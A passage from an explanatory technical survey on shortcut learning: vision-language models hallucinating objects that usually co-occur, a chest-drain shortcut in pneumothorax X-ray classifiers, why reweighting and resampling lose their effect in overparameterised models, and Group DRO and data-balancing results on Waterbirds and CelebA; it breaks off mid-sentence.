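All ten models did much worse after the removal. The comparison with RH-Bench is rough because the two tests use different images and questions, but it suggests that strong associations cause more errors than weak ones. The newest of the ten date from early 2026, so later models may do better.

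The scores also depend on how one treats hesitant answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, but it called the missing part clearly visible in only 16.1% of cases, less often than any other model. In most of its errors, it answered "visible but hard to see". Some parts were hard to identify even for OWLv2, a specialised object detector, which reached at most 65.7% accuracy on the same task.

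More computation did not solve the problem. GPT-5.2 scored 65.3% without extended reasoning and 57.6% at the highest reasoning setting, a difference that may be due to chance. Guo and colleagues also told the models that an object detector had found nothing, and most still scored below 75%. One model zoomed in on an aircraft's tail, where the stabiliser was plainly missing, and responded that the crop had cut it off.

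In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on open-weight models. They chose pairs of objects that often appear together, erased one of them from 1,595 photographs, and wrote 19,140 questions. The best model answered 64.5% correctly. Newer models had improved much more at comparing images and counting than at this task. Qwen3.5-27B scored 48.0%, while the older and larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 55.6%.

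Not all of these errors come from the object that usually appears with the missing one. Some of Zhou and colleagues' questions are deliberately misleading, such as one that asks what a skateboard's wheels are made of when it has none, so the test also measures whether a model will reject a false assumption. Across the models, accuracy was 61.5% on yes-or-no questions and 22.1% on questions that required a short answer.

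*Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. For five open models, accuracy on one type of question fell by 3.2–5.4 percentage points between original and edited photographs. Together, the three tests suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on which objects are paired and how the question is worded.

The mistake may arise after the model has processed the image. LLaVA-1.5 consists of an image encoder and a language model. *NoLan* (2026) examined cases in which the whole system reported an absent object, and found that the encoder's output could still be used to tell with high accuracy whether the object was there. This is another case in which a network encodes information that its answer does not use. The correlation may therefore come partly from text, where skis and skiers appear together as they do in photographs.

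Free descriptions can mention an object without claiming that it is in the picture, and counting all such mentions as hallucinations would exaggerate the problem. For example, describing a person as "waiting for the train" does not imply that the picture shows a train. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) sorts such phrases into types, including guesses, purposes ("a bench for people to sit on") and objects shown on a sign.

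### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is visible on X-rays, but only on those taken after the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images, and the researchers measured performance separately:

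| Pneumothorax images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Unlike average precision, AUROC does not depend on how common positive images are, so the smaller number of images without drains does not by itself explain the gap. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. The network was worst at detecting untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

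Because this compares two different sets of images, the drain may not explain the whole difference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the images with drains to also have more accurate labels. Rare or subtle cases can also be hard to classify even when no shortcut is involved. In a separate test on hip fractures, a network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Editing the drains out of the same X-rays would separate these explanations, though a poor edit could also erase the faint line that marks the edge of the lung.

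Nobody had labelled the drains before the radiologist noticed them, so a developer could not have checked worst-group accuracy for them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues more generally that the groups in which medical classifiers fail often do not match the information hospitals record. Similarly, for photographs, Singh and colleagues could test only co-occurring concepts that had labels, and another, unlabelled concept, such as a skier's pose, may account for part of the apparent effect of a person.

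Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem automatically. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing them would have had a good chance of spotting the pattern. The method worked less well on X-rays of bones and joints, where the relevant conditions were about equally common in both groups.

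Whether the network should ignore drains depends on its purpose. Someone searching an archive for past cases of pneumothorax would want it to use them, because a drain is good evidence that the patient had the condition. In an emergency department, where the task is to find patients who need treatment, the drain is useless. Context can also be informative in photographs, where a small, blurred object in a skier's hand is probably a ski pole. Singh and colleagues therefore tried to train the network to use context when it was present but still work without it. Plumb and colleagues add that removing a shortcut may not be worthwhile if the classifier is certain to be used on images that resemble its training data.

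## How reweighting and resampling work, and when theory says they fail

A developer who knows which training images are counterexamples can give them more weight in training without collecting new ones. Standard training gives the two minority groups of the triangle example only 2% of the total weight. The usual correction gives every group an equal share.

### Equal shares for every group

With n training images in K groups, the weighted loss is

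weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ w × loss(output for image i, label of image i),

where w depends on the group that image i belongs to:

w = n / (K × group size).

For the 1,000 images, this gives each counterexample a weight of 1,000 / (4 × 10) = 25 and each majority image a weight of 1,000 / (4 × 490) ≈ 0.51.

| Group | Images | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, red | 490 | 0.51 | 250 |
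| Triangle, not red | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Not a triangle, red | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Not a triangle, not red | 490 | 0.51 | 250 |

Some papers scale the weights differently. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) uses 1/(K × group size), which makes the weights add up to 1. The scale affects only the size of the training steps, so one counterexample still counts as much as 49 majority images.

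Colour and shape are uncorrelated in the weighted data. With total weights in place of image counts, the correlation coefficient is (250 × 250 − 250 × 250) / (500 × 500) = 0, and the red detector's weighted accuracy is 50%. Red now adds ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to the log-odds of "triangle", down from 3.9 in the original data.

This fully solves the problem under one explanation for shortcuts, that colour is useful when shapes are hard to see. When outlines indicate the right class 90% of the time, the best classifier now follows the outline instead of the colour and scores 90% in every group. However, average accuracy on images like the original ones falls from 98% to 90%.

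### Drawing images more or less often

Upsampling achieves the same balance by changing how often each image is drawn. At each draw, the training program picks one of the four groups with equal probability and then an image from that group. In 1,000 draws, each counterexample appears 25 times on average and each majority image 0.51 times.

Weighting and upsampling have the same expected gradient, which is the average direction of a training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one image, w the weight of that image, and n the number of images. Weighting draws each image with probability 1/n and multiplies g by w, while upsampling draws it with probability w/n and leaves g unchanged. Both average to (1/n) × Σ w × g, where the sum is over all images.

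Subsampling keeps ten images from each group and discards the other 960. Its gradient, averaged over all possible choices of those images, is the same too, but the network trains on only one choice. Forty images also contain little information about what triangles look like, so this method depends heavily on what the network has learned beforehand.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested methods for text classifiers whose labels correlated with the source of the text. Balancing the training data to remove that correlation remained a strong baseline.

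### Noisy gradients

Reweighting and upsampling can produce the same gradient on average but very different individual steps. A batch of 32 images drawn uniformly from the triangle set has a 52% chance of containing no counterexample. When one does appear, reweighting multiplies its gradient by 25. Upsampling puts about 16 counterexamples in every batch and leaves their gradients unscaled.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020) work out the difference between weighting and upsampling in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. Suppose a training step uses one image. Under weighting, the counterexamples contribute 0.02 × 25² = 12.5 to the mean squared gradient, in units of one image's squared gradient. Under upsampling, they contribute 0.5 × 1² = 0.5, which is 25 times less.

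This noise limits the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step. An and colleagues study a model with one parameter and a loss that has two valleys, one for each of two groups. The group that should matter more is rare in the training data. Training stays in that group's valley only if the learning rate is small enough, and their conditions simplify to

learning rate ≤ 2 for resampling, and learning rate ≤ 2/w for weighting,

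where w is the weight of the rare group. In their demonstration w was 6, so the limit for weighting was 0.33. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weighted version left the correct valley after a few steps and settled in the wrong one, while the resampled version stayed. With a weight of 25, the limit would be 0.08.

Lowering the learning rate does not always solve the problem. In a second model of this kind, the weighted version drifted into the wrong valley even at a learning rate of 0.12, because the noise was strongest in the valley where training should have stayed.

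The paper's practical tests are small and do not use images. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, with about eight refusals for every acceptance, the average AUROC over ten runs was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weighting and 0.952 with upsampling. In a test on house prices, upsampling lowered the mean squared error by 23% and weighting by 10–13%. Larger batches reduce the noise, and weighting and upsampling would be identical if every step used the whole training set.

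### The effect of weights fades

Weighting and upsampling share a more serious problem. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each, with class weights in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, networks with a higher weight on dogs labelled more of the test images "dog". After 1,000 epochs, the share of images labelled "dog" had no clear relation to the weights.

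On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. This suggests that even extreme weights had little lasting effect, though the comparison is rough because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

Weights also failed to correct class imbalance, their usual purpose. When Byrd and Lipton removed many images of one class and used weights to compensate, the networks still favoured the larger class. Subsampling did change the predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind and also found that weighting had a strong effect early in training that later dissipated.

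These experiments weighted classes, so they don't directly test shortcuts. They also ran far longer than many developers train. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton also tested, for three or four epochs. A developer who stops that early may still benefit from the weights.

### Why the final boundary ignores the weights

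When a linear classifier can fit every training image, gradient descent moves it towards the max-margin solution whatever the weights, so the weights lose their influence. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an image a weight of 49 is the same as putting 49 copies of it in the training set. Each copy requires a margin of at least 1, which the original already required, so the solution doesn't change.

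In the earlier example of geometric skew, the solution was a = 1.67 for shape and c = 0.67 for colour. Repeating the counterexamples' requirement 49 times does not change this solution.

Weights matter along the way because cross-entropy falls roughly as e^(−margin) once an image has a comfortable margin, and

w × e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − ln w)).

A weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from the margin, which training then has to make up. A weight ratio of 49 raises the margin of the counterexamples to about ln(49) = 3.9 above that of the majority images. All margins keep growing, however, so this fixed difference matters less and less. The table is for the case where the two margins would be equal without weights, so that colour ÷ shape would always be 0.40 without them.

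| Margin, least clear majority images | Margin, counterexamples | Colour ÷ shape (c/a) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.9 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 33.9 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 103.9 | 0.39 |

The last column also gives the shape value below which the classifier misses a new non-red triangle. At first the weights more than halve this threshold, but by the last row they barely lower it. Margins in a linear model grow only logarithmically with training, so going from the first row to the second takes about 1,100 times as much training.

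The argument applies only to a classifier that can fit every training example. If a classifier must get some examples wrong, the weights affect which ones, because errors on examples with larger weights add more to the training loss.

### A simulation of large and small models

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the model in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). They used 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 numbers that depended on the target concept and 100 that depended on the correlated concept. All 200 numbers were centred on +1 or −1, with a variance of 100 for the target concept's numbers and 1 for the correlated concept's. The correlated concept matched the label in 90% of the examples.

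The target was much harder to predict than the correlated concept. Even the best possible rule based on the target's 100 numbers would be wrong 16% of the time, while the correlated concept can be predicted almost perfectly from the other 100.

In one experiment, researchers passed the examples through a layer of fixed random features, fitted a linear classifier with group weights, and varied the number of features. The best worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. Large models fitted every training example, but their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, although their average error was lower. They did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups.

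The number of exceptions a model has to memorise explains the result. As in the theorem of Puli and colleagues, a large model can memorise exceptions by their noise, but each one adds to the size of the parameters. A model that follows the target has to memorise about 480 examples, the 16% in which the target is misleading, while one that follows the correlated concept has to memorise only the 300 in the minority groups. The second model therefore needs smaller parameters, and group weights do not change the number of examples to memorise.

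When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the correlated concept with noise, or made all the groups equal in size, large models had lower worst-group error than small ones. But on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is rare among men, the worst-group error of networks trained with group weights rose from 25.6% for the smallest to more than 60% for large ones.

They also proved a version of the result for linear classifiers with added noise inputs. The worst-group error is at least two-thirds if at least 99.95% of the examples belong to the majority groups, the correlated concept is much clearer than the target, and there are enough noise inputs. Without noise inputs, a weighted classifier can keep this error below a quarter.

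Sagawa and colleagues make the target noisy, which is probably closer to photographs than the perfectly clear target that Puli and colleagues assumed. The classifier must then memorise some examples, but which ones it memorises can vary.

### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the weights during training. Group DRO, for example, keeps raising the weight of groups with a high loss. Zhai and colleagues prove that in an overparameterised model (one that can fit every training image), adjusting the weights during training makes no difference to the final result.

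Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than images:

1. Every training step adds some multiple of each image to the parameters. The weights change the multiples, but every step remains a combination of the training images.
2. The total change from the starting point is therefore also a combination of the training images.
3. If no image is a combination of the others, exactly one such change fits all the labels.
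4. Any weighting scheme that ends up fitting all the labels must arrive at that point.

Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. Standard training, fixed weights and Group DRO all produced the same 784 parameters. Zhai and colleagues also extended the proof to very wide networks trained with squared loss. For linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, they proved that all these schemes lead to the max-margin solution.

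The proofs assume that each image's weight converges to a positive value, so they don't cover subsampling, which gives the removed images a weight of zero. The model must eventually fit every image with a positive weight, however small. Removing an image lifts that requirement, which can move the decision boundary.

The theorems describe what happens after unlimited training in linear models and in very wide networks, whose features hardly change during training. They give a reason to distrust reweighting in large models, but they can't establish that it will fail in a particular network after 20 epochs.

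### Stopping early or limiting the parameters

Since the weights matter most early in training, one remedy is to stop early. Another is L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters. This keeps the margins from growing without limit, so the early advantage of the counterexamples never becomes negligible.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, which rescales activity inside a network, each restored some of the effect of weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They expected this because dropout does not penalise large parameters. The effect of batch normalisation is harder to explain, because networks trained with it still produced large scores.

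The penalty has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network with squared loss still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of standard training by at most about √ε. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, and that nobody has a principled way to choose either for a given set of weights.

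### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of reweighting to the loss function. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, so giving an example a weight of w makes its margin larger than an unweighted example's by a fixed amount, ln w. They replace the tail of the loss with one that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/margin.

Under cross-entropy, a counterexample with 49 times the weight of a majority image has the same influence on the parameters when its margin is 3.9 larger, a difference that becomes negligible relative to the margins as they grow. With a loss of 1/margin, an image with weight w has influence w/margin², so the two are equal when the counterexample's margin is √49 = 7 times as large. That ratio stays the same as the margins grow. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained this way approaches a solution that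 does depend on the weights.

The usual weights may then be too small. In their analysis of two classes, one τ times as large as the other, the smaller class needs a weight of about τ³ for both classes to influence the classifier equally throughout training. A class outnumbered ten to one would need a weight of about 1,000. When the imbalance is severe, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least one-eighth, while the error with the new loss and these weights can approach zero.

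The tests with real networks used milder powers of the weights, 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for a small subset of CelebA. All the networks kept training after fitting every training image. The new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Raising the weights to a power improved the new loss further but had little effect on cross-entropy. With early stopping, the new loss was better on cats and dogs and about equal on CelebA. Discarding data and training with ordinary cross-entropy was also competitive.

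Other researchers adjust the network's scores instead of the loss. Zhai and colleagues explain that adding a class-specific constant to the scores affects only the course of training, much as weighting the loss does, while multiplying the scores by a class-specific factor changes the final solution.

### The case for discarding data

Throwing away 96% of the training images can reduce worst-group error, even though more data normally makes a classifier more accurate. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains this through the max-margin boundary, which depends only on the outermost training points. Those points lie further out in a large group than in a small one.

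Their simplest case has two classes on a line. Suppose 490 points scatter around −3 and 10 points around +3, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The outermost of the 490 points typically lies about 3.0 from its centre, and the outermost of the 10 about 1.5. The facing edges of the two classes are then at about 0 and 1.5, and the boundary falls halfway between them, at 0.75. This boundary misclassifies about 1.2% of the small class, compared with 0.13% for a boundary at zero.

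If the large class is also cut to 10 points, the edges are at about −1.5 and +1.5, and the boundary is at zero on average. It still shifts by about 0.4 depending on which points remain, so discarding data replaces a steady bias with random variation.

Groups of unequal size within a class instead tilt the boundary towards the correlated concept. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the large groups extend far enough beyond the small ones, the classifier approaches the one it would learn with no counterexamples. For the triangles, that classifier would use both shape and colour. In this case, subsampling lowers the worst-group error.

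This depends on the shape of the distribution. If each group's points are spread evenly over a region with a sharp edge, both large and moderately large groups reach that edge, so subsampling has no advantage. The premise of geometric skew, that larger groups contain harder cases, also follows from the argument.

To see which case real images resemble, Chaudhuri and colleagues examined the features of a network trained on Waterbirds. The groups trailed off gradually instead of ending at a sharp edge. Balancing the data also raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% when the classifier used only the four main directions of variation. This is consistent with the theory, but Sagawa and colleagues' explanation also predicts an improvement. In their simulation, balancing the groups would make the correlated concept wrong for half of the remaining examples and the target wrong for only 16%, so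 relying on the target would require less memorising.

### Between the two extremes

Reweighting works with unlimited data but eventually stops working when a model can fit all its training data. Many real cases lie between these extremes, especially when developers retrain only a network's last layer on a modest number of images. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses a linear classifier with fewer inputs (d) than training images (n).

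They consider two classes. Let q be the share of images in the smaller class. The usual weight for that class, relative to a weight of 1 for the other, is the ratio of the class sizes, (1 − q)/q. Stromberg and colleagues derive the weight that makes the errors of the two classes equal:

weight = r + (r − 1) × (d/n) / (2q − d/n), where r = (1 − q)/q.

With a 20% minority, r is 4. If d/n is 0.2, the corrected weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2 / (0.4 − 0.2) = 7.

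| d/n | Weight that equalises the errors (20% minority) |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.4 or more | None |

The formula holds only when d/n is below 2q. Since qn is the number of minority images, weights can equalise the errors only if the classifier has fewer than two inputs per minority image. Beyond that limit, the smaller class has the higher error whatever the weight.

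Subsampling does worse in this setting because it leaves only 2qn images, which raises the ratio of inputs to images from d/n to (d/n)/(2q). In the example, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The next table gives solutions to Stromberg and colleagues' equations for this case, with the class centres two standard deviations on either side of zero.

| Method | Error, smaller class | Error, larger class |
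|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Subsampling equalizes the errors mainly by raising the error of the larger class. Weighting uses all the images and considerably lowers the error of the smaller class. Most of that reduction comes from the ordinary weight of 4 rather than the correction to 7.

Equal errors are not always best either. Stromberg and colleagues prove that their weight minimises the worse of the two errors, assuming that a higher weight on the smaller class always lowers its error. This assumption fails at d/n = 0.3, where their own equations give an error of 8.4% in both classes at the equalising weight of 13, but 7.9% in the smaller class and 5.2% in the larger at a weight of 4. Very large weights make the classifier depend on a few images and their noise.

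In tests on photographs, the corrected weight worked better than the ratio of class sizes when there were only 20 images for retraining. Most of the network's features carried almost no information, so the researchers set d to the number of directions that accounted for 99% of the variation, which was three for one dataset and two for the other. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb.

The formula applies to classes of unequal size, data that follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, and squared loss. The model has no equivalent of colour, so the corrected weight can't simply replace the 25 in the triangle example.

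## Trials of reweighting on photograph benchmarks

Theory predicts that weights lose their effect in a large network that trains for long enough. Most researchers who study how much the weights help before that point use two photograph collections, Waterbirds and CelebA, usually with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues took the birds for Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs that comes with an outline of each bird. The backgrounds are pictures of oceans and lakes, or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. The target concept is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

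In the celebrity portraits of CelebA, the classifier must recognise blond hair, and the correlated concept is gender. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the group sizes:

| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Not blond, woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Not blond, man | 66,874 |
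| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond, woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond, man | 1,387 |

Waterbirds resembles the triangle example. The correlation coefficient between bird and background is 0.87, and a classifier that detected only the background would be right on 95% of the training images. In CelebA, where blond men are the only small group, the coefficient between gender and blond hair is only 0.31. Just 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so someone who knew only a person's gender would do best to answer "not blond" every time. But because blond hair is rarer among men, a classifier could still improve its accuracy by requiring stronger evidence of it for a man than for a woman.

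In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the four groups by their shares of the training set when calculating average accuracy, and most later papers do the same. The balanced validation set also has more examples of the rare groups than would usually be available. It contains 133 waterbirds on land, while a random sample of the same size from the training distribution would contain about 14.

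Waterbirds has several known label errors. According to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), about 4% of the species labels in CUB are wrong, but confusing one gull with another does no harm here because both are waterbirds. The script that sorts species into waterbirds and landbirds causes a more damaging error. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the script looks for "Tern" anywhere in a species name and finds it in "Western", so the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee count as waterbirds. Matching whole words reduces the number of waterbirds in the full collection from 2,663 to 2,483, so about 7% of the images labelled "waterbird" seem to show landbirds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on the test waterbirds, and some remedies already exceed 90%.

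*MaskTune* (2022) also reports that some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. A corrected version exists, but most researchers still use the original so they can compare results.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. It looks for the parameters that minimise

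largest of (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, ...).

Sagawa and colleagues do this with a weight q for each group. The weights start out equal and add up to 1. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Choose a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw an image from it.
2. Multiply that group's q by e^(η × loss on the image), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide every q by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
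4. Move the network's parameters against the gradient of the loss on that image, by a distance proportional to the group's q.

In the triangle example, q starts at 0.25 for each group. If the network has begun to detect red, its loss might be 2.0 on counterexamples and 0.1 on majority images. With η at 0.1, drawing one counterexample raises its group's q from 0.25 to 0.29. After ten draws from every group with the losses unchanged, q is 0.43 for each minority group and 0.07 for each majority group. Upsampling would keep all four groups at 0.25.

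If the loss is a convex function of the parameters (which rules out separate local minima), some fixed set of weights leads to the same solution as Group DRO, though those weights aren't known in advance. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so this result does not apply to them. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with one parameter and two data points in which Group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights give 1.0.

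The method did not work well with ordinary training settings. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Regularisation | Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Usual | Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Strong L2 | Standard | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
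| Strong L2 | Group DRO | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| One epoch only | Standard | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| One epoch only | Group DRO | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

With the usual regularisation, both methods fitted almost every training image. Once the loss is close to zero in all groups, Group DRO has no high-loss group left to prioritise. It made no difference on CelebA but gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

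The strong L2 penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one and kept the networks from fitting every training example. Standard training then fit the other examples at the expense of the counterexamples, and on Waterbirds it classified only 35.7% of the worst training group correctly. Group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst training group correctly and kept most of that accuracy on the test set. Regularisation alone is therefore not a remedy, since it made standard training worse.

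Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√(group size) to each group's loss, where C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. The added term doesn't change the gradient of any image's loss, but it raises the weight q of the small groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%.

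Sagawa and colleagues also compared tuned versions of standard training, upsampling of groups and Group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with standard training, 88.0% with upsampling and 91.4% with Group DRO. The corresponding figures on CelebA were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Upsampling achieved more than 85% of Group DRO's improvement over standard training without changing weights. The remaining gap was only one and a half to two standard errors. Group DRO had a clear advantage on a text dataset, where upsampling did slightly worse than standard training.

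The groups do not have to be exactly right to improve worst-group accuracy. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

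### Upsampling and subsampling compared

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested whether methods like Group DRO do better than balancing the data (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy with standard deviations.

| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
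|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| Upsampling, equal classes | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| Subsampling, equal classes | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 |
| Upsampling, equal groups | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling, equal groups | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Changing loss weights (Group DRO) | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

The three methods that use group labels show no statistically significant difference on these two datasets. Idrissi and colleagues did not include fixed loss weights in the comparison, because the method they call reweighting is upsampling.

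Standard training did surprisingly well, with a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had measured 60.0% and 41.1% with the same type of network. Most of the difference probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay, and kept the settings and the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. The best remedy then improved on standard training by only 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA. A large reported gain may therefore be due as much to a poorly tuned baseline as to the remedy.

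Subsampling did as well as the other methods with far less data. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. An epoch took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 33 for upsampling groups. Subsampling also depended least on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy across two image and two text datasets fell by 1.5 points for subsampling groups, 12 for upsampling groups and 10.3 for Group DRO. The theory of linear classifiers predicts this pattern.

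Upsampling that stops early is a mild form of subsampling, because it leaves out some of the training images. On Waterbirds, upsampling worked best when it stopped after three epochs. If an epoch is 4,795 draws, the network had by then trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times, but had never trained on about a third of the landbirds on land.

### Balancing classes during long training

A developer without group labels can still balance the classes. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, and people without blond hair outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1 in CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues tried subsampling, upsampling and weighting the loss to balance the classes when training ConvNeXt-V2, a newer network. They trained it until it fitted the data almost perfectly, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

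With both upsampling and loss weighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell as training went on and ended no higher than without any balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network memorises the 1,387 blond men because upsampling repeats them so often or loss weighting counts them so heavily. Stopping training early at the right moment appeared to prevent the decline, which would explain why upsampling classes did well for Idrissi and colleagues.

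Subsampling classes helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds because of the group sizes. On CelebA, it discards people who are not blond, none of whom belong to a small group, so the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it discards landbirds at random, which reduces the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. Idrissi and colleagues advise against ever subsampling classes. This advice seems too broad, but someone without group labels may not know which case applies.

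LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding part of the larger class, then upsampling the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. On Waterbirds, reducing the class ratio to 2 to 1 before upsampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CelebA, subsampling alone did best, at 74.1%.

They also found that larger pretrained networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, provided the classes were balanced by a suitable method. On both photograph datasets, the improvement continued beyond the size at which the network could fit every training image. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had found the opposite on CelebA with group weights. Pretraining and the method of balancing can evidently reverse the effect of size.

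### Inferring counterexamples from a network's errors

Two well-known methods look for the counterexamples themselves. Both rely on the observation that a network learns an easy correlated concept before the target, so the images it misclassifies early in training are likely to be counterexamples.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first tested when a correlation in the training data harms a classifier. They used coloured digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained on these to read the digit scored 50.3% on images whose colours were unrelated to the digit, compared with 96.4% after training on images with unrelated colours. A network trained to name the colour scored almost 100% with either training set, although the correlation was just as strong. In the digit task, the loss on matching images fell quickly while the loss on conflicting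 images rose at first. In the colour task, the two losses were almost the same.

Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. One is meant to rely on the shortcut, and its loss is

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The other network trains on all the images with the weights

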